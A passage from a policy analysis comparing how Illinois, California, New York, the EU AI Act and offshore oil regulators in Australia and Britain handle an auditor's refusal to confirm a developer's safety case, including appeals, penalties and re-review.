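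The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirms that developers do not have to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to release a model.

A registered auditor or designated verifier can withhold confirmation by writing an unfavourable report. But neither law creates a certificate, so there is nothing official to withdraw. A verifier that changed its mind could write to the developer, but the letter would have no legal effect on the model.

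The developer also cannot appeal the finding. Its staff could use the agency's website to accuse the auditor of misconduct, and the agency might investigate, but the finding would stand. By contrast, before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision.

### What SB 813 lost on the way

California's SB 813, as amended in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the state's attorney general would have designated these bodies, and certification would have given developers a defence against some civil claims. A later draft reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

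The certifying bodies would also have had to decertify models that no longer met their requirements. A developer that lost its certificate would also have lost its legal protection, so a refusal would have had consequences even without a ban on the model.

By January 2026 the bill had replaced certification with a state commission that would designate verifiers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, as the bill's source. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a later draft in which the commission would write two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for advanced safety. The final law has no commission or tiers, and it directs the agency to consider standards that others have published.

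The idea of state-designated verifiers remained, along with the rules on their independence and the power to suspend them. A weaker provision on lawsuits also remained. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing an audit. The enacted law bars the individuals doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the company soon afterward might hesitate to reject its safety case.

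### New York's law without an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require an audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify compliance. Legislators removed that requirement. The sections of the final version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover transparency, reporting, violations and disclosure, and none is about audits.

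A large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer could perhaps meet the last requirement by saying that an auditor had spent six weeks on the safety case, without disclosing that the auditor had refused to confirm it.

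A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act. If the office obtained an adverse report from an audit that a developer had commissioned voluntarily, it could use the report as a reason to investigate or as evidence that the developer had violated one of the Act's requirements. BillTrack50 (2026) lists maximum civil penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in Illinois. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It might try to use that power to require audits, but a developer would surely point out that the legislature had considered and removed such a requirement.

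### One refusal in three states

Suppose that in 2029 a large developer commits in its framework to releasing a model only after making a safety case that the safeguards stop users from getting expert help with a biological weapon. The developer writes the case and releases the model. An auditor then finds that the testers attacked an older version of the safeguards, and declines to confirm the case's top-level claim.

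In Illinois, an auditor who rejects a safety case has to report whether the developer complied with its own framework. If the developer promised only that staff would write and approve a safety case, and they did, the auditor may have to report substantial compliance despite the bad evidence. If the developer promised a successful test of the safeguards in use, the auditor can report a material deviation. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

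If an audit finds a material deviation from the developer's framework, the developer publishes the redacted report and may face a lawsuit, but the model stays on sale. The sensible remedy would be to test the current safeguards and ask the auditor for a limited re-review. The developer could instead weaken its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would not excuse the earlier breach, but the next auditor would judge the developer against the weaker framework. The Act doesn't require the next auditor to check how the developer responded to the previous year's findings.

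A Californian developer might never have hired the auditor. If it did, and the work was a covered audit, the report would probably recommend the missing test. The developer could decline to act on the report. Someone who later suffered harm and sued might obtain the report and argue that the developer had ignored a warning. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, so a copy should still exist.

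In New York the refusal has no formal place at all. The table shows where each state's law is silent.

| Question | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have an audit? | Yes, annually from 2028 | No | No |
| Who receives the refusal? | The developer; the public and two state offices get a redacted copy | The developer | Silent |
| Must the developer answer or correct it? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
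| Does release or internal use stop? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who checks a repair? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Can the developer appeal? | Silent | Silent; the auditor can contest removal from the register | Silent |
| Is there a penalty? | Only if the developer also broke the Act | None for ignoring the audit | Only if the developer also broke the Act |

### The argument over licensed private verifiers

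Fathom and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, want private verifiers to have a stronger role than California's law gives them. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the comprehension audit proposal, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023. The policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises how it would work in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government decides which outcomes are safe enough and licenses private verifiers to check for them. A developer that opts in needs certification from a licensed verifier and receives partial protection from liability in return. Verifiers that fail to secure the required outcomes can lose their licences.

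Freedman argues that this division of labour can "insulate the facts" from political choices, since politicians would set the goal and specialists would check whether a company had met it. Supporters also expect competition between verifiers to encourage better ways of measuring AI safety.

Scholl thinks competition would have the opposite effect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess packages of loans. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but a strict agency lost business immediately, while penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to respond to the same incentives by doing the minimum the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

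He also doubts that customers would correct this. People who buy a building generally want it to meet the fire code, because they could lose it in a fire. Some AI buyers might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

The threat of losing a licence or a reputation could discipline private verifiers, but a state with only three or four competent AI verifiers might be reluctant to close one. Scholl acknowledges that clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, Enron's accountants, but notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000.

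Scholl says that under Fathom's proposal, a verifier's only serious sanction is to drop its own client. This sanction is poorly suited to ordinary defects in a safety case, which an auditor may want corrected within days without ending the relationship. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would partly solve this problem by letting verifiers impose meaningful penalties.

Another answer is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers, as Hadfield and her co-authors suggest in the comprehension audit proposal. Scholl considers random assignment but says it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. This seems too strong, because verifiers could still compete for a place on the state's list, and the state could give more work to those whose findings held up when a second auditor repeated a sample of their audits. Repeat audits would also expose a lenient verifier within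 months, whereas the rating agencies went years before facing consequences for their mistakes. However, the state would have to pay for the repeat audits and find enough qualified people to do them.

Scholl's objection applies more to Illinois than to California. A developer in California gets no certificate or legal protection from a verifier, so it has less reason to look for a lenient one. In Illinois, every large developer needs an auditor and can choose a new one each year. The ban on result-based fees prevents developers from tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but an auditor may still be lenient to win next year's contract.

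The requirement to publish even a damning report offers some protection, but it begins only when the developer receives the report. The Act doesn't prohibit a developer from dismissing an auditor whose draft looks bad and hiring another, and it doesn't require an explanation for the change. It is unknown how often AI companies would do this, but companies have a long record of switching financial auditors.

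### Attempts to displace the state laws

The federal government might override these laws before anyone tests them. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state-by-state AI regulation. The next month, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. According to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, other parts of the plan had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were too onerous.

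In June 2026, a month before Illinois enacted its audit law, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would also require large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give the auditor full access to records, personnel and systems. A company that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

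Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, however long the developer takes to fix it. The federal draft would set a daily penalty, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. The daily penalty would give developers a strong reason to resolve an adverse audit finding quickly, provided that the finding showed a violation and the regulator acted on it.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says that the new majority's approach to AI is still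 unclear and that states may move faster.

The Illinois Act lets a developer choose to comply with a federal regime instead if the state's emergency management agency finds that the regime has equivalent rules on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer that made this choice and failed to meet the federal standard would also violate the Illinois Act.

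## Refusal and appeal under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, some outside assessors can keep a system off the market by refusing it a certificate. In Illinois, California and New York, a model can stay on sale after an auditor rejects its developer's claims.

Only certain AI systems need a certificate, such as software that identifies people by their faces or AI in medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models like Claude, Gemini and GPT can release them without one. These developers answer to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can restrict a model but doesn't approve it in advance. The Commission shares enforcement of the Act with member states, an arrangement Marcelin (2026) calls hybrid in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

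### Which systems need a certificate

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. Most developers of high-risk systems, including those who sell hiring software, assess their own compliance. The others need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists two types of system that notified bodies can apply to assess: AI systems covered by certain EU product laws, and biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, a public authority acts as the notified body if police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system.

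Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU accepts as a way to show compliance. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the AI system.

### How a notified body decides

A notified body that assesses a biometric system follows *Annex VII* of the Act (European Commission edition). The Act calls the company that puts a system or model on the market the "provider". The notified body examines how the provider designs, develops and tests its systems in general, and then examines the technical documentation for the system in question. As in a safety case, the provider has to support a top-level claim in this documentation, but the claim is that the system complies with the Act rather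 than that it is safe.

The provider chooses the notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another one. The body can then get evidence in four ways:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires.
- It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests.
- If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it carries out adequate tests itself.
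- It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way to check compliance.

Someone looking for signs of scheming would want access to the model much earlier. The order makes more sense for a face-recognition system, because ordinary tests reveal most of its errors and the provider has trade secrets to protect.

If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which can carry conditions. Otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. Annex VII has no separate outcome for cases where the body can't reach a conclusion. But because the body can certify only a system that complies, a provider that withholds evidence should expect not to get a certificate. Apollo has no comparable leverage if OpenAI withholds evidence from it.

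### Suspension, correction and appeal

According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for biometric systems, and the notified body can extend it. While the certificate is valid, the body audits the provider periodically. It can also visit the premises where the provider develops its systems and retest a certified system.

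If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44*, a law firm's copy of the same article, adds that the body must act proportionately and give reasons.

Suppose a certified face-recognition system starts to misidentify more people when customers install a new type of camera. The notified body could give the provider 30 days to fix the problem, and restrict the certificate to the old cameras if the provider fails. The system may stay in use during those 30 days, because the provider gets a chance to correct the problem before the body restricts or suspends the certificate. The body therefore has to consider the danger of continued use when it sets the deadline.

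Providers must have a way to appeal against a notified body's decisions. The article that requires this doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether the decision applies in the meantime. The last point matters little to a provider whose first application has failed, since it has no certificate and stays off the market either way. It matters more to a provider appealing a suspension, which could lose months of sales if the suspension applies during the appeal.

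A refused provider might prefer to try another notified body. If it sent the same application, it could not honestly sign the declaration that the application had not been lodged with any other body. A revised application would not hide the refusal, because Article 45 requires each body to tell the others which certificates it has refused, suspended, withdrawn or restricted (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 45*). Illinois has no comparable protection against a developer that dismisses one auditor and hires a more lenient one.

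A lenient body can also lose its designation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, the national authority must investigate a body that seems to be failing in its duties, and may restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If a body doesn't meet the requirements for its role and the member state fails to act, the Commission can step in, according to Mishcon de Reya. But Scholl's worry that lenient private verifiers in America win business long before they are penalized applies here too, because providers still choose their assessors.

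### Defective training data

Under Annex VII, if a system fails the requirement on training data, the provider must retrain it before applying for a new assessment. The notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data.

The rule prevents the paper safety that Feakins and colleagues complain about. If a developer trained a face-recognition system on too few photographs of older people, better documentation would not help the system recognise them. Retraining also changes the model, so a new assessment seems justified because the notified body can't rely on results from the old version.

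In other cases the retraining rule is too blunt. A provider might have good data but no record of how it collected them, which could also breach the Act's data requirement. Retraining on the same data would not fix this, so the provider needs to find the records or replace the data. In another case, the data might represent adults well and children badly. The provider could then limit the system to adults, for whom the existing data might be adequate, but Annex VII, read literally, would still require it to retrain after a refusal.

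Both providers would do better to deal with the defect before the body decides, while the body can still ask for the missing records and the provider can presumably narrow the intended use. A body that suspects a problem with the data should therefore raise it early and formally refuse only for defects that require retraining.

Annex VII also doesn't define retraining. A company that builds its system on another firm's general-purpose model may be able to fine-tune that model but not retrain it from scratch. The amended Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply, but it doesn't specifically require the supplier to retrain its model. If the defect is in the supplier's data, the company may have to change suppliers.

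The Omnibus keeps the retraining rule for AI in regulated products, so the rule could also apply to a medical device manufacturer. The rest of the refusal procedure for those products comes mainly from the relevant product law.

### Changes to a certified system

A provider that already has a certificate must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, in which case it assesses only the change.

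Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a system as new if its intended purpose changes or if it undergoes a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This should stop a provider from getting a certificate for an easy use and then adding harder uses by supplement.

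The distinction between the two procedures is not always obvious. The test cases in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) include a system for evaluating job candidates and a medical device that works with other AI systems.

| Situation | What the provider must do | What the notified body assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal because of training data | Retrain the system and apply again | The whole system |
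| Refusal for another reason | Annex VII prescribes no repair; a new application is the likely route | Annex VII sets no narrower scope |
| Planned change to a certified system | Tell the body in advance | The change alone, if the body decides that a supplement is enough |
| Substantial modification of a certified system | Get a new assessment | The whole system |
| Continued learning within limits that the provider set in advance | Stay within those limits | Nothing further; it assessed the limits at the start |
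| Certified system that no longer complies | Correct the problem by the deadline | Whether the correction restores compliance |

A supplement is close to a limited re-review. The body that did the original assessment checks the change and decides whether a partial check is enough. A refused provider has no equivalent right, even if the body found only one defect.

The difference is partly justified, because a body assessing a change to a certified system can compare the new version with one it has already accepted as a whole, whereas a refused system has never met all the requirements. But if the defect was in one set of tests and the system has not changed, repeating every other part of the assessment would waste effort. Annex VII doesn't forbid the body from reusing its earlier work, so it could make the second assessment much shorter.

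### The experience with medical devices

Notified bodies assessed medical devices long before the AI Act, and some will probably also assess medical AI under it. The Omnibus lets bodies that already work under EU product laws do this if they have passed checks on matters such as independence and expertise. It gives them 18 months, until late January 2028, to apply for designation under the AI Act itself.

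The notified bodies' trade association, Team-NB, doubted in April 2025 that they would have everything they needed. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of a lack of data for additional tests of medical AI. The European Health Data Space, a planned system for sharing health data, could help, but Team-NB did not expect it to be fully running when the high-risk rules took effect. Team-NB also complained that the harmonised standards were late. It thought notified bodies might manage without them, but said that efficient assessment depended heavily on them.

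The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, but the shortage of test data weakens a notified body's power to run tests directly. A body with no independent data may have to reuse the manufacturer's, and its tests will then leave out any group of patients missing from that data. Without settled standards, two bodies might also reach different decisions about the same device, and a refused manufacturer would have better grounds for an appeal.

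A position paper is evidence of what notified bodies find difficult, but not of how often they refuse a certificate or how many refused manufacturers fix the device and succeed on the second attempt. Those figures would better indicate whether notified bodies will use their power to refuse certificates for AI systems.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models face different rules. According to the European Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting their duties under the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through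 the process, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

The developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and includes any external evaluations it can share. The Code has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the evaluator and the developer. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the evaluator cannot impose a hold. But a critical evaluation should normally reach the AI Office, which has powers the evaluator lacks.

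### From a request for documents to a ban

*Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a developer for its documentation and any further information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also prompt such a request.

The AI Office can evaluate the model if this information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel. Article 92 allows the European Commission to appoint outside experts and to demand access to the model, including its source code.

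Detailed rules followed in July in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The last of these is roughly what Altman promised outside evaluators in September. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation doesn't mention interviews with staff.

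When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both work with developers, so this could count against them. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically, which is probably wise because so few people can do the work. The Commission can dismiss an expert because of a developer's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

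The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can request next:

- steps to comply with certain duties under the Act;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. A private auditor's refusal is not enough to justify the second kind of measure, because the concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92. The refusal could still give the AI Office a reason to start that evaluation.

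The developer can also propose its own remedy. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. This works much like conditional acceptance and draws on the developer's knowledge of its own system, but the developer may offer whatever burdens it least. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision to close the matter relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

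In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making a general-purpose model available, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the closest thing in the Act to a hold on a general-purpose model.

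These rules provide for market bans and recalls, but neither Article 93 nor the regulation mentions stopping training or internal use. The Commission might try to cover internal use through measures to reduce risk or other interim measures, but it is unclear how far those powers extend.

### Fines and the route to court

The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, far more than Illinois can impose. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, withholding information or access, or failing to carry out a requested measure. It must consider any commitments the developer has made, including under the Code of Practice.

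Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, with up to 50 pages plus evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file, including other companies' confidential documents, if they agree not to pass anything on. This partly solves the problem of secret evidence, because they can examine it for the developer without revealing a competitor's secrets to it.

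The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. This carries some risk, because the court may increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it. The court can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, so a developer can also challenge a restriction on its model. Under the EU's treaties, a court case does not suspend the Commission's decision unless the court orders a suspension. A ban would therefore normally stay in force during the case, like the hold in a comprehension audit.

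### Systems built on a company's own model

Both sets of rules apply when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of most such systems. If one of them needs a certificate, as an emotion-recognition system might, the Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body that acts on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly.

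The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than Articles 91 to 93 provide for models. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. If the AI Office finds non-compliance, it can order the company to correct the problem within a reasonable period. If the company doesn't, it may face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers apply to the company's duties regarding the system, so they do not give the AI Office a general right to inspect how the company trains its models.

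### Use of the powers so far

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It calls technical talks with developers about compliance its "first tool of choice" and intends to use formal powers when talks are not enough. It does not appear to have announced a fine, a formal evaluation or a market restriction since then. The talks may have led developers to change their safeguards, but outsiders can't tell unless the Commission or the developers publish the results.

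The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt until their developers significantly change the design. A provider that wants to sell a new biometric system in December 2027 will have to apply for its certificate earlier, so notified bodies could issue their first refusals before the duties take effect.

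## How offshore and nuclear regulators handle a deficient safety case

Notified bodies have little experience of refusing AI systems, but the regulators of oil platforms and nuclear reactors have judged safety cases for decades, and much of their procedure deals with cases that aren't good enough yet. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and Australia has a similar system. In both countries, an operator may not run an installation until a public regulator has accepted its safety case. A company with a new platform therefore loses money until it fixes any defects in its case, which gives it a good reason to fix them quickly.

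### Early comments on the design

Australia's regulator is the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority, known as NOPSEMA. Under Australia's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, a safety case must describe the facility, its safety management system and a formal safety assessment. In that assessment, the operator has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and work out how likely and how serious each accident would be. It then lists the measures needed to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. (A later version replaced the original text of the regulations after 30 March 2026, so some details may have changed.)

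NOPSEMA can influence a project well before it receives a safety case. A company planning a new production facility must send NOPSEMA a design notification before construction starts, early enough for NOPSEMA's comments to affect the final design. NOPSEMA normally has 90 days to comment. According to its *Design Notification Scheme Assessment*, it cannot reject the notification and can only ask for more information. But the operator must later set out NOPSEMA's comments in the safety case and explain how it changed the design in response, or why it didn't. NOPSEMA can't accept the safety case until it is satisfied that the design adequately addresses its comments.

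Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers usually write the safety case after the model is built. The Australian procedure suggests a remedy, which is for the regulator to comment before changes become expensive. This doesn't require an early veto, because the operator listens knowing it will need the regulator's acceptance later.

NOPSEMA may also require an independent validator to check the design, construction and installation of a new facility. The operator and NOPSEMA must normally agree on the scope of this check before the operator submits the safety case. The operator must satisfy NOPSEMA that the validator had the competence, ability and "access to data" to form an independent opinion. NOPSEMA can't accept the safety case if the validator lacked that access. Under the same rule, an AI developer would want its auditor to have enough access, because too little would delay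 acceptance of the developer's safety case. Apollo had no such rule to rely on when it thought OpenAI had set too narrow a scope.

### Requests for more information

Suppose an operator's safety case for a new platform doesn't explain how workers would reach the lifeboats if a gas fire blocked the main stairway. NOPSEMA can send a written request for the missing analysis and must allow the operator at least 30 days to reply. If the operator supplies everything requested by the deadline, the reply becomes part of the safety case, and NOPSEMA must take it into account.

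NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) limits how often NOPSEMA may ask an operator for more information, although the regulations set no limit. After two requests about a new safety case, NOPSEMA assumes that the operator can't provide what is needed and generally rejects the case if it still falls short. NOPSEMA may ask again if the operator misunderstood a request or if a small clarification would probably settle the matter, but it must record its reasons.

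The limit stops an operator from submitting a weak draft and relying on the regulator's questions to improve it. The limit would be harder to apply to AI, because auditors and developers are still working out what good evidence about a model's hidden aims would look like, and two rounds of questions may be too few. METR raised more than two dozen points about Anthropic's sabotage report, and some of Anthropic's answers led to new doubts about its experiments. An auditor could still set a limit in advance and explain any extension, as NOPSEMA does.

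NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new safety case. If it can't meet that deadline, it must send the operator a proposed timetable, and its policy also requires it to explain the delay. The regulations pause the deadline while NOPSEMA waits for information about a design notification, but they contain no such rule for a safety case, so two 30-day requests for information could use up 60 of the 90 days.

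NOPSEMA's policy is to treat its own inability to decide as a sign of a poor safety case, unless there is another explanation. It would rather reject the case on time than keep asking questions. An auditor following this approach would reject a safety case if it could not reach a conclusion. That seems fair if the operator controls the missing evidence. It would be less fair if no existing test could answer the question, but even then the operator would not have shown that the facility was safe.

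### Resubmission and rejection

Before rejecting a safety case, NOPSEMA must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to revise and resubmit it. The operator chooses the changes. If NOPSEMA is still not satisfied with the resubmitted case, it must reject it. The operator can then submit a new one.

The table combines the time limits in the regulations with those that NOPSEMA sets itself.

| Step | New safety case | Revision of an accepted safety case |
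|---|---|---|
| NOPSEMA's time to decide | 90 days | 30 days |
| Minimum time for the operator to answer a request | 30 days | 10 days |
| Usual limit on requests | Two | One |
| Time to resubmit after a proposed rejection | Up to 180 days | Up to 180 days |
| NOPSEMA's time to decide on the resubmission | 90 days | 30 days |
| Effect of a final rejection | The operator can't proceed on the basis of that case | The old safety case stays in force unless NOPSEMA withdraws its acceptance |

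An operator with a defective new case could spend 90 days in the first assessment, 180 days on repairs and 90 days in the second assessment, or 360 days in total. The process could be shorter if the operator resubmitted early, or longer if NOPSEMA needed an extension.

NOPSEMA's policy describes the procedure but doesn't give the number of safety cases the regulator accepts, sends back or rejects. Even if nearly every operator succeeded on the second attempt, the acceptance rate alone would not show whether operators had fixed the deficiencies or assessors had become more lenient after a year of delay.

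### Partial and conditional acceptance

A safety case can cover several stages in a facility's life, such as installation, operation and dismantling. NOPSEMA may accept it for some stages and reject it for others, so a defect in the plan for one stage need not delay the rest. If the plan for installing a platform is sound but the plan for detecting gas leaks during production is not, the operator can install the platform while it fixes the production plan.

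The regulations also let NOPSEMA attach conditions or limitations to an acceptance, but it does so only in exceptional circumstances and with its chief executive's agreement. Unless the problem has another cause, NOPSEMA regards the need for conditions as a sign that the safety case is poor and prefers to reject it. By contrast, conditional passes are a normal outcome in the comprehension audit proposal, and certificates under the EU's AI Act can carry conditions.

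NOPSEMA's preference for rejecting a deficient case over accepting it with conditions means that the operator has to fix defects before it can start. If a regulator instead accepts a case on condition that the operator installs better alarms within six months, the facility may already be running when the deadline passes, and the regulator has to decide whether to shut it down. The disadvantage of rejection is that one small defect can delay an otherwise sound project. The second chance to submit makes this less harsh, since the operator can fix the defect without starting a new application.

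### A narrower review of revisions

An operator must submit a revision of an accepted safety case if, for example, it plans a modification that the case doesn't adequately cover, or if a series of small modifications would significantly change the overall risk. It must also submit one if the technical knowledge behind the case becomes outdated, or if the facility loses a control measure that is critical to safety. A full revision is due every five years regardless.

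For most revisions, NOPSEMA concentrates on the reason for the revision and does not reassess the whole safety case, which is close to a limited re-review. It can still act on problems it finds outside that scope. For example, if assessors looking at a new compressor notice a problem with the fire pumps, NOPSEMA can reject the revision and also ask the operator to revise the safety case already in force. The operator then has 21 days to object or propose different terms, but it must comply with NOPSEMA's decision.

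If NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the operator can normally continue under its old safety case. This makes sense if the revision was for new equipment, which the operator can leave uninstalled, but much less sense if the operator submitted it because a gas detector failed or new research showed that the old case was wrong. NOPSEMA's policy therefore requires it to consider withdrawing its acceptance of the old case after such a rejection. Before withdrawing acceptance, it must normally give at least 30 days' notice and take account of any repairs the operator has made.

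### Britain's private verifiers

In Britain, the operator of an offshore production installation must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before it plans to start operating, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. The regulator, called the competent authority, brings together the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the government's energy department. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance on an earlier set of rules, says it is an offence to operate without an accepted safety case. Under the current rules, the maximum penalty for breaking them is two years in prison.

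The operator also needs a private verifier. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the verifier examines the parts of the installation that are critical to safety or the environment, and tests them where appropriate. It reports its findings to the operator and recommends repairs. The operator must take "appropriate action" and record what it did. HSE says this checking continues throughout the installation's life, so it doesn't end when the regulator accepts the safety case.

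The operator must draw up the plan for this work with the verifier, or at least consult the verifier, and record any reservations the verifier has about it. The same applies to the list of critical parts. Suppose the operator leaves an emergency valve off the list because it believes a second valve would be enough. If the verifier disagrees, the operator must record the objection. The operator can still leave the valve off, but it must consider the verifier's reservations and then state in the safety case that the list is suitable.

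The verifier's opinion is separate from the regulator's decision. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, much as AI developers choose their auditors. The verifier may not check work it was responsible for, and it must be independent enough of the operator's management to stay objective. But HSE notes that the verifier has no duties under the 2005 rules. The operator must by law run an effective verification scheme, and HSE can examine the verifier's work when inspecting the operator.

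| | Private verifier | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The operator | The government |
| What does it judge? | Whether critical parts are suitable and in good repair | Whether the whole safety case meets the legal requirements |
| Who receives its objections? | The operator | The operator |
| What must the operator do about them? | Take appropriate action on reports, and record reservations | Satisfy the regulator before operating, or appeal |
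| Can it stop operation? | No | Yes |

METR's role in its reviews of Anthropic was much closer to the verifier's than to the regulator's. Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to answering a reviewer's disagreement, and Illinois doesn't require a developer to respond to an adverse audit. A British-style duty to record each reservation and what the company did about it would burden a developer very little. The record would be most useful if somebody with the power to stop a release had to read it, because otherwise the developer could write "we disagree" beside every entry and go ahead with the release.

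### Suspension and appeal in Britain

The British regulator can direct an operator to revise an accepted safety case and must explain why each revision is necessary. If it doesn't accept the operator's revision, it can suspend the existing case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation if it believes the measures in a safety case are insufficient to prevent a major accident or limit its consequences.

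An operator can appeal against a refusal, a suspension, an order to revise its case, or even a finding of fact that affects it. The appeal goes to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who under the 2015 Regulations must appoint someone else to decide it. If there is a hearing, the appointed person must give at least 28 days' written notice. The hearing is private, and both sides are entitled to appear.

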